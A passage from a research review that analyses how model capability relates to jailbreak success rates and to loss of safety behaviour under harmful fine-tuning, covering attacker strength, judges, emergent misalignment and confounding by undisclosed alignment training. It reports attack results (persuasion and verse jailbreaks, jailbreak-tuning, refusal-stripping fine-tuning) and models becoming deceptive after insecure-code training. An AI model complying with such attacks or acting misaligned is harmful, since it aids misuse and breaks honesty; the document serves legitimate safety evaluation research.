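| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 53% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 | 37% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 29% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 23% | 94% |

Against the weak attacker, capability looks strongly protective, with the ASR falling from 82% to 23% as capability rises. Against the strong attacker, capability seems to make almost no difference, because the ASR is close to 100% for every model. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, seems fairly robust to the weak attacker but nearly defenceless against the strong one.

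Differences between targets also become hard to see at the floor. Panfilov and colleagues observed no ASR above 20% when the target was far more capable than its attacker, with a gap below −3.5. Converting ASRs to logits can't restore information that the experiment never collected. With 50 requests per target, ASR can only be measured in steps of two percentage points, and Panfilov and colleagues had to count ASRs of 0% and 100% as 1% and 99% to keep the logits finite.

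The ranking of attacks by strength also varies with the target. One of the four attacks that Panfilov and colleagues ran, which relies on persuasion, was the least effective overall but did better than the others against some of the best-protected models. Results also depend somewhat on the requests used. On ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, all the attackers succeeded more often and the curves were steeper, though their general shape was the same.

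Ceilings and floors explain why a slope might vanish, but not why it would change sign. The sign can change because the ASR depends on a model's ability to carry out a request as well as its willingness. If the attacks are strong enough that nearly every model complies, willingness stops varying and the ASR rises with ability. If the attacks are weak relative to the targets, willingness falls as the targets improve, and the ASR falls with it. Ren and colleagues' human-written jailbreaks may belong to the first situation, since the people who wrote them were presumably more capable than the models they targeted. Both studies could then be right about different parts of the range.

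The table doesn't fit this explanation well, however. Even the half-billion-parameter model reaches 97% against the strong attacker, so limited ability can't be reducing its susceptibility much. The number of tries may explain the high rate.

### Tries, judges and system prompts

Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 tries worked. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^25. A model that gives a harmful answer on only 13% of single tries would then reach 97%, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model does. The invented weak and strong models, with single-try ASRs of 0.18 and 0.48, would score 99.3% and almost exactly 100%, so the difference between them would almost disappear.

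The tries are not independent if a model doesn't know the answer, because repeating the attack overcomes refusals but doesn't give the model the missing knowledge. As the number of tries grows, willingness approaches 1 for both models, and their ASRs approach their abilities, 0.2 and 0.95. More tries then make the capable model look less safe. Whether or not the tries are independent, adding more doesn't make a capable model look safer, so the number of tries alone can't explain Panfilov and colleagues' result.

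The choice of judge could in principle reverse the trend. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack measures only willingness, and it gives the less capable of the two invented models an ASR of 90% and the more capable one 50%. A judge that looks for harmful content gives them 18% and 48%. On the same answers, ASR therefore falls with capability under the first judge and rises under the second.

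Real judges differ by about as much as these invented ones. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate answers from four models on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared 1,361 of these ratings with automated scores. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, while the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, overestimated it by 0.013. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.819 for the HarmBench classifier.

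Keyword judges remain in use because they are free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one on about 215,000 answers. An answer counts as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and does not start with an error message or a provider's block message. The paper also reports its results with a language model as the judge, so readers can check whether the conclusions depend on the choice of judge.

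*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a strict criterion that requires an answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Such a criterion gives more weight to ability, so it should make capable models look more susceptible than a lenient one does. But the judge probably explains little of the disagreement between the two pooled studies, because Panfilov and colleagues scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier and Ren and colleagues took their requests from the same benchmark.

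The system prompt, an instruction given to the model before the user's message, is a more likely explanation. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the safety-focused system prompt written for Llama 2, so that all would start from the same standard for refusals. With this prompt, the models rarely answered plain harmful requests. More capable models may benefit more from such a prompt because they follow instructions better. Among Ren and colleagues' chat models, the correlation between capability and IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, was 57.8%.

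But following instructions under attack is a different skill. On a test of whether models follow rules when a user tries to trick them into breaking them, the correlation was only 16.1%. The system prompt may therefore tilt the results towards capable models mainly when the attack is mild. Panfilov and colleagues used it for all their targets, so we can't tell from their data how much difference it made.

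### Sample and period

Ren and colleagues tested open models from mid-2024 or earlier. Panfilov and colleagues' 29 targets include later open models and closed ones from 2025, such as OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. If developers improved their safety training over that period, the newest and most capable models would resist attacks better even if capability itself did not make models more resistant.

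One result is evidence against this explanation, at least for the newest models. Panfilov and colleagues found that the curve for the open Qwen2.5 family closely predicted how often attacks would succeed against the closed reasoning models. At a gap of −2, their fitted lines predict an ASR of 22% for Qwen2.5-72B, between 21% and 23% for OpenAI's three reasoning models, and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Gemini appears better protected than its capability would suggest. However, the lines for the closed models fit rather loosely, and no attacker in the study was as capable as these targets.

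Among the older Llama models, the relationship reverses and the more capable model is much easier to jailbreak, which matches the direction Ren and colleagues report. Against the strong attacker from the table, the fitted ASR is 14% for Llama-2-70B and 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, which came out more than a year later and scores nearly twice as high on MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 2's heavy safety tuning, which also made it refuse harmless requests.

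Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a single curve relating the targets' ASR to their capability. They excluded the three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 model as outliers when reporting how well it fits (R² = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit). All four have fairly low capability scores and low attack success rates, so including them would weaken the trend. Ren and colleagues' sample also includes them, but two rank in its upper half by capability and two in its lower half, so they probably add noise without changing the slope much. The choice of model families can clearly affect the slope.

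### Analyses that could separate the explanations

Only seven models appear in both samples, too few to tell whether the attacks or the models caused the disagreement. Running both kinds of attack on one set of models would settle this. Varying the system prompt would also help, as would keeping the result of every try, which would let analysts calculate the ASR for one try and for 25 from the same data.

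Analysts can test the willingness-ability split on answers they already have by fitting two regressions, one for the compliance rate and one for the share of compliant answers that are harmful. If the split explains the disagreement, more capable models in both samples should comply less often but give a higher share of harmful answers when they do comply. If the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample comply more often, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

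The second regression can be misleading because a model that refuses more may answer only the mildest requests, so its answers look less harmful for reasons unrelated to ability. A separate measure of ability, such as accuracy on harmless questions of similar difficulty, avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues used this measure in their experiment.

Some scoring systems already collect what the two regressions need. For each answer, the StrongREJECT judge records whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

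(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Like the ASR formula, this score multiplies willingness by ability, but it grades answers instead of marking them yes or no. An average of the final scores therefore still mixes willingness and ability. To separate them, authors would need to publish the refusal rate and the quality ratings separately.

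*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) rates an answer on two scales, one for whether it endorses the harmful aim and one for whether it gives material help. An answer that warns against an act but explains how to do it still scores for material help. A clear refusal scores 0 on both scales.

For attack strength, the regression needs one row for each pair of model and attack, and an extra term:

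logit(ASR) = b0 + b1 × capability + b2 × strength + b3 × capability × strength + b4 × alignment + error

When the regression includes an interaction between capability and attack strength, the slope for capability is b1 + b3 × strength, so it can differ between weak and strong attacks and even change sign. Strength could be measured by the attacker's benchmark score or by its success rate on models outside the sample. Ready-made prompts have no attacker to score, so the analyst can instead estimate a separate capability slope for each attack.

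The regression's outcome is a logit, and in logits the slope between the Qwen2.5 1.5B and 72B models is about −0.9 against the weak attacker and −1.2 against the strong one. The ASR falls by 25 percentage points against the weak attacker and by only 5 against the strong one, but the smaller drop is a ceiling effect. If the 0.5B model replaces the 1.5B model, the slopes become −1.3 and −0.4. Because the interaction depends so much on one small model, it is weak evidence either way, and nothing in this family suggests that a stronger attacker reverses the trend.

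## Does capability predict how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training?

Results are more consistent across studies of fine-tuning attacks than across the jailbreak studies. In most of the fine-tuning studies, larger models lose more of their safety behaviour than smaller ones after the same training. But the regressions use the number of parameters, not a capability score, and the trend is much clearer within model families than across them. The regressions also don't show whether large models have weaker safeguards or learn more from the same examples.

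### The regression on 24 models

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same procedure. The models come from eight series: two generations of Google's Gemma, three of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and Yi 1.5. They ran three separate experiments on each model, each time hiding a small share of bad examples in harmless data. The bad examples were answers to harmful requests, politically slanted commentary, or code with a security flaw that appears only when the prompt names a certain year.

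After each of five passes through the data, they scored the model and subtracted the score it had before any fine-tuning. For harmful requests they used the StrongREJECT judge, which scores answers from 0 to 1. They then fitted

change in score = a + c + b × log(parameters) + error

where a is a separate constant for each series and c a separate constant for each share of bad examples. Because every series has its own constant, b compares large and small models of the same series. Whatever a developer did in the same way to all the models in a series, including its general approach to safety training, therefore drops out.

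After five passes, b was 0.063 for harmful requests (standard error 0.020), 0.040 for political slant (0.017), and 0.024 for the hidden code flaw (0.016). The last is not distinguishable from zero. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gains 2.3 × 0.063 = 0.145 more on the harmfulness scale, about a seventh of the scale. The standard errors depend on whether the 24 models or the eight series are treated as independent, and the paper's text and table caption are inconsistent about which was assumed.

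Larger versions of Gemma 2 picked up less of the bad behaviour, against the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight slopes is probably extreme partly by luck. They therefore used an estimator that pulls each slope towards the average of the others. Gemma 2's slope was still −0.063 for harmful requests, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative, and −0.141 for political slant, with a probability over 99.9%. For the code flaw, the probability was only 64%.

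They suggest that Google may have trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation). They also note that the 2-billion-parameter version is more susceptible than other models of its size. If the small model is the unusual one, the larger Gemma 2 models may not be especially robust. Without Gemma 2, the slope is significant for all three kinds of data after every pass, except that the result for the code flaw is borderline after the first. But one exception in eight series is not rare, and there is no independent reason to leave Gemma 2 out.

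### Closed models and capability checks

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's GPT models, but OpenAI's moderation system blocked several of the results, leaving too many gaps to identify a trend. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) got fuller results in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They fine-tuned closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to comply with particular jailbreak prompts, then measured the models' harmfulness with StrongREJECT. The strongest type of attack brought every model close to the maximum score, which left little variation for capability to explain, much as with the strongest jailbreak attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' data.

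Results vary more under weaker attacks, and in several cases the more recent models were more vulnerable. This may point to a link with capability, but newer models are not always more capable. Murphy and colleagues' main regression estimates an average score for each combination of model and attack, not a slope against capability.

Murphy and colleagues also compared vulnerability to prompts with vulnerability to fine-tuning, and found a consistent positive correlation. Each point in the comparison is a jailbreak, scored once as a plain prompt and once as the basis of a fine-tuning attack on the same model. The correlation therefore means that a stronger jailbreak tends to make a stronger fine-tuning attack. It doesn't show whether a model that is easy to jailbreak is also easy to corrupt, which would take one point per model to test. The correlation held when they removed jailbreaks that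 scored zero, but they caution that they had few points.

Across models, vulnerability to jailbreaks and vulnerability to fine-tuning could even move in opposite directions as capability rises. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak, but when they fine-tuned their attacker models to remove refusals, the larger ones lost their safeguards more easily and the smallest often needed several attempts. They report this in an appendix, without a regression. They also adjusted the training by hand when a model's safeguards persisted, and the largest models generally got lighter training. Their observation therefore describes how much effort it took to remove each model's safeguards, whereas Bowen and colleagues measured the harm after a fixed effort.

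Both groups checked whether the corrupted models had kept their general ability. Murphy and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Three scored about the same before and after jailbreak-tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy after every kind of fine-tuning. In Panfilov and colleagues' models, scores on the harder MMLU-Pro changed by at most 4 percentage points.

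However, a multiple-choice exam like MMLU-Pro can miss some of the capability loss. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions, the four largest Qwen2.5 models lost 14 to 18 points. The three smallest lost at most 6, although they started with lower scores, and Llama-3.3-70B lost nothing. A model that keeps its knowledge but follows instructions less reliably may give worse answers to harmful requests, so a regression that uses only MMLU-Pro would miss the damage to some models.

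### Emergent misalignment across families

Narrow harmful training, such as training on insecure code, can lead to broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model can develop it and still refuse harmful requests. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for a copy trained on secure code. But its accuracy on a deception benchmark was 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the secure copy. A regression on refusals would have shown almost no damage to this model.

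The table lists the twelve open models by size. Each gap is the alignment score of the copy fine-tuned on secure code minus the score of the copy fine-tuned on insecure code, in points.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
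| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | no data |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o, with an estimated 200 billion parameters, had a gap of 2.38. The correlation of 0.67 between size and gap depends heavily on the four largest models. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the rank correlation between size and the average gaps in the table is about 0.4. With only nine models, it would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero. Schreiber and Goldstein suspect a threshold at around 200 billion parameters. A threshold would also fit an earlier study they cite, by Dickson, which covered models from 1 to 32 billion parameters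 and found low rates of misalignment throughout. Larger models in that study were slightly less affected, but the difference was not significant.

When the training data was reckless medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. But the alignment test includes questions about people's safety and welfare, which is close to what the training taught. A large model that learned the reckless advice more thoroughly would therefore score worse even if its behaviour elsewhere had not changed. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the correlation was 0.72, and seven of the twelve models became less truthful.

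Domingues and colleagues avoided this overlap by leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets, using the same procedure and a single run for each of the 104 combinations. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and averaged the increases. In the table, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The last column shows the average change on three capability benchmarks.

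| Model | Parameters (billions) | Susceptibility | Capability change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Domingues and colleagues report no clear relationship with size, and the rank correlation in the table is −0.12. A sample of eight models is too small to detect anything but a very strong trend, and none of these models is above the suspected threshold. The two newest, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, are the least susceptible, which could mean that developers have got better at preventing this kind of damage, but the pattern doesn't hold for the other six. Ministral's score may be too high because some of its apparent misbehaviour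 may be lost ability, though Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and is only moderately susceptible.

Llama-3.3-70B, which is in both tables, shows almost no effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment but has the second-highest susceptibility here. The training data probably explains the difference. Domingues and colleagues found that, on a short set of questions that most earlier studies used, insecure code produced no misaligned answers on average across their eight models, while other datasets produced many. A model's place in the ranking therefore depends on what it was trained on, and a study with one dataset can't separate general susceptibility from susceptibility to that dataset.

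### Which change counts as damage

These studies each measured a different outcome, and which model looks more fragile can depend on the outcome chosen. In a hypothetical example, models X and Y are scored for harmfulness from 0 to 1. X had light alignment training and Y had heavy alignment training.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.55 |
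| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Change from before | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gap between harmful and harmless | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change as a share of the room left | 0.50 | 0.53 |

X is more harmful than Y after the attack, but Y's harmfulness increased more. The harmful content raised harmfulness by the same amount in both models. As a share of the maximum possible increase for each model, their total increases are nearly equal.

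Murphy and colleagues and Panfilov and colleagues focused on behaviour after the attack, which matters most to someone worried about misuse. Bowen and colleagues used the change in behaviour from before the attack to after it. Schreiber and Goldstein used the difference between the effects of harmful and harmless training, to exclude the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Domingues and colleagues divided the change by the largest possible increase, (after − before) / (1 − before), because misbehaviour that is already common cannot increase much.

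Measuring susceptibility as the change in harmfulness from before fine-tuning can by itself create a trend with model size, because models that start out safer have more room to become harmful. If developers give their larger models more effective alignment training, and an attack then makes every model equally harmful, a regression will show that larger models are more susceptible. Bowen and colleagues include a separate constant for each model series, but this does not prevent the problem if the larger models within a series also start out safer. Reporting each model's scores before and after fine-tuning would let readers check for this.

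### One recipe, unequal doses

Even with a perfect outcome measure, giving every model the same training does not give every model the same dose. Suppose that harmfulness after training on n bad examples is

1 − exp(−v × n / s)

where v is how fast the model learns and s is how strong its safeguards are. This is a deliberately simple formula, but it shows the problem. Take a small model with v = 1 and s = 1, and set n to 0.5 in arbitrary units. Its harmfulness is 39%. A large model that learns twice as fast, with equally strong safeguards, reaches 63%. A large model that learns at the same speed, with safeguards half as strong, also reaches 63%. Only the ratio v / s affects the result, so no amount of data on harmfulness alone can separate the two.

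The slope also depends on the number of training examples. With a tenth as many, the small model reaches 5% and the large one 10%. With six times as many, they reach 95% and almost 100%. The gap is 24 points at the original number but only about 5 at the other two, so a study can find a strong trend or almost none depending on how many examples it uses. Murphy and colleagues saw something like this in two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash when only a small share of the training examples was harmful. Raising that share to 100% increased the older model's harmfulness by around 50 points but the newer one's by only 10 to 20, because the newer model was already near the maximum.

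To separate learning speed from weak safeguards, Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. In the formula, a fast learner would also pick up a harmless habit faster, reaching 63% when the small model reaches 39%. A model that differed only in having weaker safeguards would pick it up no faster than the small one. Bowen and colleagues had not run this test.

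Their slope for harmful requests rose from 0.037 after the first pass to 0.062 after the second and 0.063 after the fifth. If larger models only learned faster, the slope should have shrunk as smaller models caught up, so this counts a little against learning speed as the whole explanation. But their training step size fell to zero by the end, so the smaller models may have run out of training before they could catch up.

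Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, but its copies were still as well aligned as the copies trained on secure code, and misalignment appeared only later. Llama-3.1-70B showed no significant misalignment until after step 28, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model none until after step 32. If every run had stopped at step 8, the correlation between size and misalignment would probably have disappeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training a model past the point where it has learned its task. Larger models might then look more fragile because they learn the task sooner and spend more of the run overtrained.

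Size alone can't explain the timing, because the DeepSeek base model is just as large but became significantly misaligned only after step 36 in one run and never did in the other. Step counts also aren't comparable across these models, because Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each one. When GPT-4o was trained on the same data with a much lower learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance, but its misalignment gap fell by about three quarters, from 2.38 to 0.56.

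A model can also receive less fine-tuning than intended. Most of these studies used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate was 13.5% before fine-tuning and 13.7% after. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may be the reason for the small change, since the add-ons reached the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. Its score of 0.001 may therefore reflect the fine-tuning method more than the model's safeguards. Without this model, the rank correlation between size and susceptibility in their table is exactly 0.

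In ordinary models, too, the add-ons make up a smaller share of a larger model. For a square weight matrix with d rows, an add-on of rank r has 2dr trainable numbers against d² original weights, a share of 2r/d. Doubling the model's width halves that share. This would tend to make larger models look more robust, the opposite of the learning-speed effect. Bowen and colleagues still expect full fine-tuning to give similar results.

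One answer is to search for the most damaging settings for each model separately. *TamperBench* (2026) does this for 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack, which makes the comparison depend less on arbitrary training choices. The result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a standard recipe, and the worst case is probably what someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know. But a thorough search pushes many models towards maximum susceptibility, where the differences between them disappear. Searching longer on one model than on another would also make the dose unequal again.

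Another option is to measure how much training it takes to break a model, much as Panfilov and colleagues did informally, but such figures are not yet reliable. *TamperBench* cites earlier work observing that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

Developers could supply much of the missing data, because they can test their own models before release. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Outside researchers have to produce the data for other models, usually with one fine-tuning recipe and one or two runs per model.

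If they also measured how fast each model learns a harmless task, they could add it to the regression:

damage = b0 + b1 × capability + b2 × learning speed + error

Learning speed is probably partly a result of capability, so controlling for it removes part of capability's effect. The regression should control for learning speed if the question is whether more capable models have weaker safeguards. It should leave learning speed out if the question is whether more capable models are riskier to open up to fine-tuning, because an attacker benefits from a model that learns quickly just as much as from a weak safeguard.

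## How can a regression account for alignment training that developers do not disclose?

The regression for attack success needs a number for each model's alignment training, and developers rarely publish one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. New scoring criteria and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Analysts therefore have to use an indicator they can observe from outside.

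### Five possible indicators

The simplest indicator of alignment training is a flag that is 0 for a base model and 1 for a chat model. Ren and colleagues in effect used one when they analysed their base and chat models separately, and they had no other variable for alignment training. The flag does not distinguish helpfulness training from refusal training. In a study of chat models only, the flag is always 1, so it cannot explain differences in susceptibility between them.

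Coding a base model as 0 for alignment training can mislead, because the model may already refuse many harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), the base version of Qwen refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, the base version of LLaMA 47.5% and that of Ministral 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add safety examples to it. Instruction and safety training raised the refusal rate of all three models, but Qwen's could rise by at most 2.5 points.

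Chat models also differ greatly from one another. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 instruction-tuned open models on harmless and harmful prompts. The table shows how five of them, all of similar size, scored on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
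| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |

All five would get a 1, although DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers about a hundred times as often as Llama-3-8B.

A more informative indicator is the refusal rate on plain harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak. Anyone can measure it on any model, and it reflects what the training achieved. But it depends heavily on the choice of requests. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), models' compliance rate ranged from 14.7% for requests about human trafficking to 85.7% for requests about surveillance, and the choice of model accounted for only 14.6% of the variance in the results. The refusal rate also varies little across models when nearly all of them refuse, as in Panfilov and colleagues' study, where all targets had a safety-focused system prompt.

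The analyst has to count refusals of harmful requests, because refusals in general are a poor guide. Across Al Hasan and Biswas's 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had a correlation of −0.032 with the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely. With so few models, the true correlation could be from about −0.46 to 0.41. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. The two findings are compatible because Al Hasan and Biswas count an answer to a harmful prompt as safe if it contains nothing unsafe.

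A regression can include a label for the developer or model family, which captures whatever a developer does to all its models, disclosed or not. Some evidence suggests these shared effects are large. Al Hasan and Biswas found that from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Their statistical comparison of the Llama and Qwen families was inconclusive (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for unsafe answers) because each family had only a few generations. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), the developers' safety ranking stayed the same from one generation to the next, with Anthropic's models the most resistant and Mistral's Pixtral the least.

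Some gaps between developers are very large. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for harmful requests written in verse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the hand-picked poems, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 10%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano answered none. This comparison exaggerates the difference between companies, because Haiku and nano are small models and the paper found that smaller models refuse more than larger ones from the same developer. However, Anthropic's models had low rates of answering at every size.

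A developer label cannot capture differences in alignment training between models from the same developer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have comparable capabilities, but their attack success rates differed substantially in a public attack competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Llama 2 and Llama 3.3 differ even more in Panfilov and colleagues' fitted curves. A family label handles such changes better, but it adds a constant for every family to a regression on a small sample.

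A regression can use release date as a proxy for the industry's general progress in alignment training. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found lower success rates on newer models, especially within a family. But developers can train new models against attacks that are already public, so part of this trend may reflect the age of the attacks. Release date also doesn't capture reversals such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3. Since newer models tend to be more capable, release date is strongly correlated with capability score.

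Panfilov and colleagues say that the compute spent on safety training might be a better measure than the target's MMLU-Pro score, but they use the score because developers rarely disclose that compute. The score then stands for both capability and defences, so their slope can't separate the two. Ren and colleagues estimated total training compute for 21 of their 26 chat models, in some cases as 6 × training tokens × parameters. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Most of this compute is pretraining, so the estimate is a second measure of capability. Its correlation with the MT-Bench scores was 79.8%, against 78.7% for the capability score.

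Even exact figures for safety compute would not show how the training affected the model. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 resisted their attacks because it refuses too many requests, and that Llama 3 8B resisted them because Meta trained it on adversarial prompts. The same amount of compute could produce either kind of protection, or neither.

### What a poor indicator does to the regression

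Adding a noisy indicator to a regression removes only part of the confounding. To see how much remains, suppose that capability has no effect and only alignment training matters. Put capability C, alignment training A and the outcome Y on scales with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Y be the logit of the attack failure rate, so that higher means safer, and let

Y = βA + error

where A and C have a correlation of ρ. The analyst can't observe A, only an indicator I that equals A plus random noise. The reliability λ is the share of the indicator's variance that comes from A, so the variance of I is 1/λ.

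The regression of Y on C and I has two slopes, b1 for capability and b2 for the indicator. Least squares chooses them so that the leftover error has no correlation with either predictor. This gives two equations:

b1 + ρb2 = βρ

ρb1 + b2/λ = β

From the equation for capability, b1 = ρ(β − b2). Putting this into the equation for the indicator gives

b2 = βλ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

and therefore

b1 = βρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

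The true effect of capability is 0, but its estimated coefficient b1 is 0 only if the indicator is perfect (λ = 1), alignment training has no effect (β = 0), or alignment training is unrelated to capability (ρ = 0). If β = 0.5, ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, then b1 = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.64) = 0.2 / 0.68 = 0.29. Without any indicator, b1 would be βρ = 0.40, so including the indicator removes only about a quarter of the error.

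| Reliability of the indicator | Slope for capability (truth: 0) | Slope for the indicator (truth: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 0.50 |

When the indicator of alignment training has a reliability of 0.5, capability looks more than twice as important as alignment training, even though only alignment training affects susceptibility. The indicator gets the larger slope only once its reliability reaches about 0.7.

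A poor indicator of alignment training helps less when capability and alignment training are more closely linked. With λ = 0.5, about half of the original error remains if ρ is 0.2, but 91% remains if ρ is 0.95. The problem is therefore worse when developers give their strongest models the most alignment training.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how often controlling for an imperfect measure of a confounder produces false findings. In its example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings in swimming pools, and the analyst controls for heat with people's ratings of how hot a day felt. The simulated ratings have a reliability of 0.40, which is typical for a single survey question. In simulations of 120 days, ice cream sales still appeared to predict drownings 92% of the time. In one such simulation,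 the correlation between the two was 0.33 after controlling for the ratings and −0.02 after controlling for the actual temperature.

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias, so a false slope becomes more likely to look statistically significant. In the example with λ = 0.5, the false slope of 0.29 would have a t-value (the slope divided by its standard error) of about 1.4 with 29 models, which most analysts would dismiss. With 100 models, the t-value would be about 2.6, enough to call the slope significant.

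Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a model that treats the indicator as a noisy measurement and includes its reliability. If nobody knows the reliability, the analyst should try a range of values. In the example, an assumed reliability of 1 gives a capability slope of 0.29, 0.7 gives 0.21, the true value of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.4 gives −0.5. Values below 0.32 are impossible because they would imply a correlation above 1 between capability and alignment training. Even the sign of the slope therefore depends on the assumed reliability, which the regression can't estimate.

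An analyst can partly estimate the reliability of refusal rates by measuring them on two separate sets of harmful requests. If the two rates are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between them across models equals the reliability of each. This estimate accounts only for noise from the choice of requests, and the two rates could agree perfectly while measuring something other than alignment training.

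### Refusal rate as a control

The refusal rate on plain harmful requests is the most attractive indicator because it is continuous and can be measured without the developer's help. But it measures alignment training only indirectly, and capability affects it too. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), small models with higher MMLU scores were much better at resisting direct harmful requests.

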